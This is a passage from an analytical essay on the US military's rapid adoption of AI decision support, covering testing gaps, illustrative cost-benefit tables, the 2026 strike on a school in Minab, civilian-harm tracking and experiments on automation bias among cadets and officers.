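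Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test on which leading language models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and the results matter less when a model is summarising documents it has been given. The figures are a reason to test each model on the military task, which takes longer than 30 days if the Pentagon lacks the staff. Kane and Chaudhry note that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of leading AI models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

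Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on the number of strikes. In a hypothetical case, staff without software strike 100 targets and get 10 wrong. With software, they halve their error rate but strike 1,000 targets and get 50 wrong. A supporter can point to the lower error rate, and a critic to the fivefold rise in mistaken attacks.

Cutting tests may not even save time. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and then work around it. Probasco's interviews support this. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps at first doubted that AI was any use for artillery, but they adopted the system because they learned from experience when it worked. They later switched off algorithms when they noticed the accuracy slipping.

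### What rivals have adopted

The war in Ukraine provides some of the clearest evidence of AI decision support being adopted during combat. Kahn and colleagues name three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. At a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had cut decision times in her country from hours to minutes. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that she meant this partly as a warning, because a person supervising several systems may not spot a wrong recommendation in time.

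The evidence about China and Russia is less specific. Kahn and colleagues write that both, like the United States, are experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how states are developing ideas of "intelligentized warfare", a term most closely associated with the Chinese military, in which forces use AI throughout their operations. Such a doctrine shows what officers hope to do, but not how many units have working software or whether the software finds the right targets. Given the secrecy, China may or may not have an equivalent of Maven.

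So the premise is true in the sense that rivals are trying to catch up, but delay is dangerous only if they are succeeding. Hegseth's strategy describes the United States as already ahead in adopting military AI but does not estimate its lead. If rivals keep their present pace, a one-year pause would leave the United States two years ahead if it now leads by three years, but behind if it leads by six months.

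Kane and Chaudhry accept that there is a competition but think the outcome depends much more on how broadly a military uses a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. They welcome the removal of old barriers and want the next effort to go into policy, training and evaluation. They would consider a year spent on that work progress, although it would count as delay under the strategy's measure of deployment velocity.

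The rivalry also makes it less safe to assume that the software is accurate. Annett and Giordano warn that pressure to keep up can make organisations less willing to evaluate and reconsider what they are building. The more strongly they believe that China is close behind, the less they may test whether a tool works. A rival under the same pressure may field a tool that wastes missiles on the wrong targets, and matching it would bring no advantage.

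### Can exercises replace live experience?

Much of the experience behind Maven came from exercises. The 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, with the companies' engineers sitting beside the soldiers. That is how the soldiers caught the algorithm that did worse when the weather changed. The tools in DASH-2 had only two weeks of development. The strategy itself funds more such learning through a project called Ender's Foundry, which builds AI-enabled simulations.

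Exercises cannot fully prepare officers for combat. Enemies invent decoys that no trainer has thought of, and people on real streets behave differently from those in the simulation. Officers who sensibly overrule the system's recommendations in training may stop doing so when missiles are landing on their own side.

A force can gain some of this experience without acting on what the software recommends. Suppose analysts in a real operation choose targets in their usual way for three months, while the software produces its own list that they cannot see. Reviewers then compare the two lists and investigate the disagreements. They would learn how the software performs against a real enemy, but not how officers behave when they can see its recommendations. The force would still lack that experience, but this is a smaller gap than supporters of rapid adoption suggest.

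The strategy's 30-day rule weakens the premise. An operator's sense of when to distrust a model may be of little use once another model replaces it. If the Pentagon renews its models that often, some of the experience it gains this year will be out of date next year anyway. General habits, such as checking the source documents, would last longer, and an exercise can teach those.

The premise is most convincing for data and networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said that putting a model on classified systems takes a great deal of work, so he could not simply activate a few others when the Pentagon fell into a dispute with Anthropic. An armed force that began this work on the first day of a war would benefit late. But a force can connect its databases years in advance without letting any software influence an attack.

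### Buying, planning and releasing

People who warn against delay may mean delay in buying AI tools and connecting them to a force's data, in using them for planning, or in letting them determine whether a weapon is released. The evidence for avoiding the first two delays does not necessarily apply to the third.

Delaying a purchase is risky because contracts and security approvals take months and an enemy will not wait for them. Buying a poor tool usually wastes only money and time, so long as nobody relies on it.

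A great deal of planning work is better done faster. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the Air Force's special operations command, told lawmakers that AI tools had rapidly lowered the classification of intelligence during the Iran war so that drone operators could receive it sooner. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* also quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, as warning that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. He expects AI to help identify targets, but wants operators to be confident that force will be delivered only where they intend. An officer can consistently support adopting AI quickly for processing intelligence while wanting to move slowly on its use in delivering lethal force.

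The 18th Airborne result and the DASH trials are evidence about planning and preparation. Neither tested what happens if an officer stops checking targets. A force that adopted the tools fully but kept a proper check on each target would lose only the time the check takes. If software cuts planning from 19 minutes to one and the officer then spends ten minutes on the target, the whole process takes 11 minutes, which is still faster than before.

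The distinction also affects how much testing a tool needs before deployment. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that Trump's June memorandum treats speed and safety as processes that can run in parallel, whereas earlier policy required new tools to pass a review before deployment. The parallel approach is reasonable for a tool that drafts supply plans, since staff can correct errors as they find them, but much less so for a tool that decides on attacks, since staff may find an error only after the attack.

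### Missiles, drones and the September memo

In defence against missiles and drones, delay in releasing a weapon can be deadly. The attacker has chosen the timing, the defenders may have a minute to respond, and if they do nothing the missile hits. The target is also a physical object with a recognisable speed and shape.

Hegseth addressed a different kind of delay in a memo dated 28 September 2026. He told officials to treat slow handling of requests for counter-drone equipment as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). These delays last weeks or months and come from radio frequency permits, software approvals and safety reviews. Shortening them gets a jammer to a base sooner but does not change how long the guard operating it has to identify what is flying overhead.

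According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the memo's principles are that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. This is more balanced than the January strategy, in which Hegseth had already stated which risk was greater. Under the memo, officials should also give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and should generally finish legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A purchase counts as a success only when operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely.

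Officials have more to explain when they refuse or delay a request than when they approve one. An official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, directs officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Coverage of the memo mentions no matching requirement for officials who approve a request to record the risk of action.

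The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, states that the memo does not change the rules on when forces may use counter-drone weapons. The announcement gives no hit rates or false alarm rates for the systems that the memo is meant to speed into service. Those rates matter because many of the bases are in the United States, where civilian aircraft also fly.

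Crews making fast defensive decisions have erred both by relying on a computer's output and by rejecting it. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 did so partly because its computer gave the crew misleading information. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Speed alone would not have prevented either mistake, though better use of the Aegis information might have prevented the second.

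Most of the case for speed does not apply to a planned strike on a building. The attackers choose the time, and the building will usually still be there the next day. They have inferred that it is a command post, and another hour of checking could show that they are wrong. If they wait, they may miss the officers inside, but that loss is seldom comparable to a missile hitting a crowded base. A mobile launcher is an intermediate case. It can drive away and may fire the next morning, so a commander has good reason to hurry, but she has more than one minute and can often keep a drone overhead while someone checks the target again.

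### Putting numbers on delay

Suppose the Pentagon can field a system now or in a year, and there is a 5 per cent chance of war during that year. In invented units, having the system in a war would bring a benefit of 100, so waiting forgoes an average benefit of 5. Fielding it now would cause 2 units of harm from peacetime accidents, plus 40 from wartime errors if war comes, which averages another 2. The average harm is therefore 4, less than the benefit forgone by waiting, so the Pentagon should field the system now. If the wartime benefit were only 60, waiting would forgo an average of 3, and the Pentagon should wait. The two choices are equal at a benefit of 80.

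A higher chance of war strengthens the case for haste less than one might expect, because it also raises the expected harm from wartime errors. With a benefit of 60, fielding the system now would make sense only if the chance of war exceeded 10 per cent. If wartime errors would do as much harm as the system does good, no chance of war would be high enough to justify fielding it now.

The Pentagon could also field the system only for planning. Suppose this gives 70 of the 100 units of benefit, while accidents subtract 1 unit and wartime errors subtract 10.

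| Choice | Expected benefit | Accidents | Expected wartime errors | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Field for planning only | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Field for planning and release | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, fielding everything now is better than waiting, so Hegseth's sentence would be true. But fielding the system for planning alone is better still, and an argument that compares only haste with delay leaves out that option.

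Most of the inputs are unknown. Analysts can only guess at the chance of war with a given rival in a given year, and fielding the system may itself change that chance. The benefit depends on the enemy, and the public results from exercises and trials can't be used to calculate how many more battles the system would help win. The Pentagon may be able to estimate the harm from wartime errors using its records of the Iran war, but it has not published an estimate. The example also assumes that waiting a year would avoid all the early errors, but waiting would only postpone them if the system were just as faulty next year.

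Testing can narrow some of this uncertainty in less than a year. Suppose the harm from wartime errors is equally likely to be 40 or 100, and the Pentagon must choose between fielding the whole system and waiting. Fielding it now loses 0.5 on average. A three-month test that showed which figure was right would let the Pentagon field the system for the remaining nine months if the harm were 40, gaining 0.75, and hold it back if the harm were 100. The average gain would be about 0.4, which is better than fielding the system untested or waiting the whole year.

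## Whether AI support would spare civilians

The calculation above counts mistaken attacks only as a harm of fielding AI too soon. Some supporters argue that people working without AI already kill civilians by mistake, so if software would prevent some of those deaths, delaying it also leads to civilian deaths.

### Tired people and outdated records

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He was defending robots that fire without human approval, but several of his reasons also apply to decision support. Software does not become frightened, angry or tired, and it can combine more sources than a person could read in the same time. Arkin also thought it could avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress notice only facts that fit their expectations.

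Much of his evidence concerned human failings. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines who responded in Iraq agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. A machine might well treat them better, but the survey did not test one, and it covered troops on the ground rather than analysts at screens.

Later advocates have been more specific about what software could do. In March 2018 the US government told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that the same technology could make commanders more aware of nearby civilians and improve their estimates of harm. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, drew on the ways past strikes had gone wrong to propose tools that would warn operators when people had entered the target area since the harm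 estimate, or that would recognise a protective symbol such as a red cross. The targeting experts in the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV wanted targets to be checked automatically against public maps.

There is plenty of evidence that people misidentify targets, including the Kabul strike of 2021, but much less evidence that software makes fewer such mistakes. The Pentagon has published no comparison of mistaken strikes with and without AI, and in the early tests of Maven, human analysts recognised objects better than the software did. But those tests have little bearing on the tools that Lewis and Ilachinski proposed, because recognising a truck is a different task from noticing that a building has changed hands.

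A program that searches for schools gives commanders reasons to take targets off the list. But an armed force can buy a program that searches for launchers, which gives commanders more to attack, without ever building one that searches for schools.

### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

Software that makes each strike more accurate may also make many more strikes possible. In the earlier invented example, software halved the error rate from 10 per cent to 5, but mistaken attacks rose from 10 to 50 because strikes rose from 100 to 1,000. With ten times as many strikes, the error rate would have to fall below 1 per cent for the number of mistakes to fall.

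Supporters can reply that the military aim determines the number of targets. If winning requires 100 strikes, the force will carry out 100 with or without the software, and the software reduces mistakes from 10 to 5. If winning requires 1,000 strikes, staff without the software would eventually carry out all of them and make 100 mistakes.

| What fixes the number of strikes | Mistakes without software | Mistakes with software |
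|---|---|---|
| The aim requires 100 | 10 | 5 |
| The aim requires 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Staff strike as many as they can prepare: 100 without software, 1,000 with it | 10 | 50 |

With these error rates, software spares civilians unless it leads the force to strike many targets the force would otherwise have left alone. Those extra targets may also be less reliably identified, because staff presumably start with the targets they know best. In Gaza, according to one of the officers who described Lavender, the army lowered its threshold for attacking on days when targets ran out.

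The pace of the strikes matters as well as their number. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong for the same reason, such as an old database entry, and staff discover the fault after two days. At 100 strikes a day, the force will have hit about 2 of the 10 by then, and staff can recheck the rest. If it strikes all 1,000 on the first day, it will have hit all 10.

To find out what determined the number of strikes in a real campaign, an investigator would need the target list that commanders drew up before they knew how many targets the software could handle. If forces struck that list and stopped, the campaign's aim determined the number, but if staff kept adding targets whenever they had spare capacity, the software helped determine it. Strike totals from similar campaigns before and after forces adopted the software would also help.

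### The pace of the Iran war

The best available test of whether AI support spares civilians is the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces used AI more in this war than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas. Their tools included Maven and Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how Claude can be used.

Kurilla, who led US Central Command before the war, has said that gathering and analysing data limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan in the late 2000s. Data analytics, and later AI, let US forces strike far more often. He said the system his command built could handle over 1,000 targets a day, with room for more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but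 before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven.

Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that far more sites were targeted in the first days of the war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign (The Intercept, 2026). This suggests that forces that can prepare targets faster will strike more of them.

But people, not the software, chose the pace. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. A commander with that aim might have wanted to hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, as US forces did, whatever tools the staff had. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, roughly a third of what Kurilla said the system could handle, so finding targets was probably not the main limit for most of the war. Maven probably did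 let the staff prepare more strikes for the first day than they could have prepared without it in the same time. In the weeks that followed, the limit may have been a fixed list of targets or a shortage of aircraft and munitions, and the public evidence fits either explanation.

By about 11 March, the Iranian Red Crescent had counted more than 1,300 civilians killed, while Central Command declined to give an estimate. Deaths are a poor measure of how accurate the strikes were, because a strike that correctly hits a launcher can kill people living nearby, and one that hits an empty warehouse by mistake may kill nobody.

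### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some of the pupils were children of Guard officers and others were local children.

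An American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, according to the Bloomberg investigation, but logged them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. The site was still classified as a Guard facility. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry in March 2026 found that Central Command had made a targeting mistake using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

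*US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. If that is right and the school was one of those targets, commanders overrode a warning, which would be a worse failure than never receiving one.

Published death tolls range from about 150 to 180. In the first week, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had been killed. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI* (2026) cites Iran's ambassador to the UN as saying at least 175 people died, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) gives Iranian claims of 168 to 180.

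On 9 April the Minab prosecutor cut the official death toll from 168 to 156. He counted 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a foetus. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) describes an investigation by the news outlet Drop Site that also found at least 156 deaths. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children.

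A toll of 156 or 157 is therefore the best supported. Fox News quoted an Iranian-American journalist who objected in March that nobody outside the Iranian regime had confirmed any figure. The list of names resolves much of that objection, although many of its sources are Iranian media. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, still gave the older figure of 168 in November, when it reported that Iran had started proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

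Accounts also differ on the time between the missiles. A photo caption carried by Fox News puts it at about 40 minutes, while a teacher who survived, quoted by Airwars, put it at less than a minute. In 40 minutes, somebody might have noticed the mistake and called off the second missile.

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. On 13 March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. The Pentagon delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the investigation's report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The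 Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force the Pentagon to hand over the report. By late November, news coverage had not reported its release.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The mission, whose findings are not binding, concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

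### What is known about AI's part

In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role in the mistake. The fullest account since then comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg. They said staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI because they expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

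Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts do not promise.

If the officials are right, people left a wrong label in a database for about a decade, Maven passed it on unchanged, and some staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. On that account, no image classifier mistook a school for a barracks, and the software contributed to the error, but less than the phrase "AI strike" suggests.

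Public accounts do not establish whether an algorithm or a person put the school among the recommended targets, whether Claude processed anything about it, who approved the strike, or how long that person spent on the file. Without those facts, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the officer who approved the strike had in effect delegated the decision.

### A warning about speed, or a missing check

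Critics of rapid adoption treat Minab as a warning. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. According to Military Times, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The best support for this reading comes from officials who described the investigation, who said that one of the causes was the order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

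Supporters of more AI can point to the same facts. Online maps clearly labelled the school, and its website had plenty of information about its students and teachers. An automatic check of each target against public maps might have flagged the school even if no one had time to check by hand. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many.

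Such a check looks practical even at the pace of the first day. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the check flags 8 of them along with 90 sound targets, perhaps because a map is out of date or a school is next door. At ten minutes per flagged target, four analysts could review all 98 in about four hours. The check would still miss two wrong targets, and an enemy who knew about it could label a barracks as a school.

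The database entry behind the error in Minab had been wrong for years, so haste did not create it. Slower planning would have given people more chances to catch the error, but only if someone had looked at a recent image or a map. Supporters are right that a systematic check could have helped, but anyone with a web browser could have made that check without AI. Maven combined more than 150 data sources and still did not prevent the mistake, although some staff were relying on it to flag bad intelligence.

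### Who counts the errors

The Pentagon also had specialist civilian-harm teams, built up after the Kabul strike, whose job was to look for civilians near a target. Hegseth cut them by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten members to one, people with direct knowledge told Bloomberg. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A review was not mandatory, though it had become routine, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

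The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm included counting mistakes. It had 11 objectives, made up of 133 actions. In May 2026 the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), published a review of the plan. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, but it had not fully met any of them by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

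Slow hiring and poor guidance from the steering committee explain some of the shortfall. In February 2025, senior officials also proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the work had largely stopped. The steering committee no longer met, many specialists had left, and the Army had ended funding for a database that would have recorded civilian harm in a standard form from 1 October 2025. The Army had also stopped paying instructors for red-team training, which teaches staff to challenge their own side's assumptions, including those about what a target is.

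The inspector general concluded that the department may not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. Army Times (2026) reported that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader, "You are in violation of the law right now."

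The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete several conclusions from the review, while a former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called it a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security, a website on law and security, reports concerns about the inspector general's political independence but says many of the review's findings match earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. The inspectors finished their work in September 2025, so the review cannot establish whether the cuts contributed to the strike in Minab.

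The Intercept also reported that, as the review came out, the top US commander in the Iran war said his forces had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The humanitarian case for AI support is that a smaller share of strikes goes wrong with AI than without it, and nobody can confirm that without a way to corroborate such reports.

If the true error rate had fallen from 10 per cent to 5, reviewers would need to examine about 435 randomly chosen strikes made with the software and another 435 made without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. If each review took one person a working day, a team of ten would need about four months. Central Command had one reviewer when the war began, who would have needed about three and a half years.

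News reports cannot replace a random sample of strikes as a measure of the error rate, because reporters do not discover every mistake. If 50 of 1,000 strikes are wrong and reporters discover five of them, the apparent error rate is 0.5 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent. Reporters are also far more likely to discover a mistaken strike on a school than one on an empty warehouse.

The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. The assistant could let a small team examine many more strikes. But if it relies on the same records as the targeting staff, and those records list a school as a naval facility, it may count a strike on the school as a success.

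## Whether the human check works

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that, before the strike on the school in Minab, some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Lyngaas reported Hegseth's assurance that "AI is not making lethal decisions", but that is little comfort unless staff also catch the software's mistakes. If staff rely on the software to check the data and everyone else relies on staff to check the software, an error can get through without anyone looking for it.

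### Why people accept a wrong answer

Kahn and colleagues describe two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving an attack on a bread truck that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. If the officials' account is correct, the staff who relied on Maven for a warning before Minab made an error of omission.

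In a laboratory experiment described in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid monitored their instruments worse than those without it. They missed events the aid failed to report, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be fully reliable.

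Limited attention is part of the explanation. Checking takes effort, and people have less reason to make that effort when an answer is already on the screen. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that systems which reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over judgement they should keep. Hehir (2026) makes a seemingly opposite complaint in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, that AI produces more data than people can process. The same officer can face both problems if AI reduces the work for each target but greatly increases the number of targets.

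Earlier correct outputs also build trust. If a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, more than a third of officers will see no error in their first 50 recommendations, even if they check each one perfectly. They would be right to think the system is good, but they may also decide that checking it is a waste of time. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

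Time pressure makes deference more likely because the machine's answer is ready before the officer has reached one. With 30 seconds left, an officer who has not finished checking must either accept the recommendation or refuse it on a hunch.

Refusing a recommendation is also harder to defend than approving one. Suppose an officer rejects a correctly identified launcher, and it kills soldiers an hour later. The log will contain the software's correct identification and the name of the officer who overruled it. An officer who approves a wrong target can point to the software, the analyst and the procedure, though this excuse may fail because the nearest operator often takes the blame for a system's faults. Psychologists have found that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would make refusal easier to defend. But in a headquarters where commanders keep asking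 for more targets, refusal may be noticeable enough to be seen as an action.

### Rejecting the machine when it is right

People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's output even when it is better than their own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people forgave a human forecaster's mistakes more easily than an algorithm's. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

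Refusing to use a machine is sometimes a sensible response to evidence rather than aversion, as when soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms whose accuracy had slipped. But if a tool has proved better than the staff at spotting launchers, an officer who ignores it because it once marked a bus as a launcher is making a mistake, which can also get people killed. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* notes that distrust can prolong the approval of targets, which could affect the outcome of a war.

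An officer can make both errors in the same shift, accepting every vehicle label without checking it and rejecting every estimate of civilian harm on principle. Training officers to be more suspicious of machines might correct the first error but worsen the second.

### Cadets and the general public

The most direct evidence on American soldiers comes from an experiment Kahn and colleagues ran at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or younger, who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

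Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each try whether they were right. Ten trials of 10 or 7 seconds each followed. The first five were easier, with enough of the aircraft visible to work out the answer. In the harder five, something could completely hide one of the three features.

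Each participant gave an answer, then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers labelled the source as either extensively tested for the task or still being tested, and randomised the source, the label and whether the advice was correct. Participants received no advice in a ninth of the trials.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
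| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easy trials where the AI was wrong (modelled) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |
| Coded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

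The brackets in the third row give 95 per cent confidence intervals. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

The experiment is good evidence about automation bias, but its figures for algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But only someone whose first answer was wrong can reject correct advice. Because the advice was correct about half the time, even participants who guessed at random would have had a wrong first answer and correct advice in only about a quarter of trials. A rate of 44 per cent is therefore impossible unless the count includes people who were right from the start,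 received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

A cadet who makes the same mistake as the AI has no reason to switch, so resisting wrong advice does not always mean catching the error. If the cadets did as well on the easy trials as in practice, 77 per cent started with the right answer when the AI was wrong and about 8 per cent then abandoned it, leaving about 69 per cent who caught the error. The same calculation for the public gives about 34 per cent. Both figures are rough because practice had no time limit, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage came as much from knowing the aircraft as from distrusting the AI.

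The comparison also cannot show that West Point's training made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues accept. The academy selects its students, all of whom expect to use such systems in war, and one of the three researchers works there. The public sample came from nine countries, and its members answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

The public sample comes from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the UK, China and Russia. The sample was representative except in China and Russia, where it covered only city dwellers. The study found that people with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards aversion, those with a little leaned towards automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most.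 The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their competence. A short course of a few hours could therefore leave an officer more trusting without making the officer better at finding mistakes. However, very few people reached the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

### From a survey to a command post

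Identifying aircraft in seconds is somewhat like air defence, but much less like deciding whether enemy officers use a particular house as a command post, because even a clear picture of the house would not show whether they do.

The experiment probably made people look better at checking than they would be in a headquarters. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven operator sees the yellow box and the object together. About half the advice was wrong and participants got feedback only during practice, so they couldn't build trust over weeks of correct outputs. No superior was demanding more targets, and nobody had to justify a refusal. The task also left out errors of omission, the kind staff seem to have made over Minab.

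Other differences give officers in a real headquarters an advantage over the cadets. The officers may have minutes or days instead of ten seconds, and colleagues who can disagree with them. They also know that a mistake could kill someone, which gives them a reason to concentrate that cadets taking part for course credit did not have.

As Wood and colleagues stress, the result may not carry over to other kinds of military AI either, because they have different faults. A cadet who resists a wrong aircraft label by comparing three shapes with a chart might still fail to notice that a language model's summary had left out a report.

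### Senior officers and Israeli soldiers

Cadets are years away from approving strikes. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach future senior commanders (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented systems whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature affects their judgements.

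The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

Lushenko's experiment measured officers' attitudes towards AI systems described to them. He defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. None of the officers had to find an error, and an officer can sincerely prefer AI under human control and still approve the 40th recommendation of the night without reading it. The questions concerned strategic decisions during a crisis, though Lushenko argues that similar considerations probably apply on the battlefield. He also warns that officers may adopt AI, or say that they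 trust it, because their leaders expect them to.

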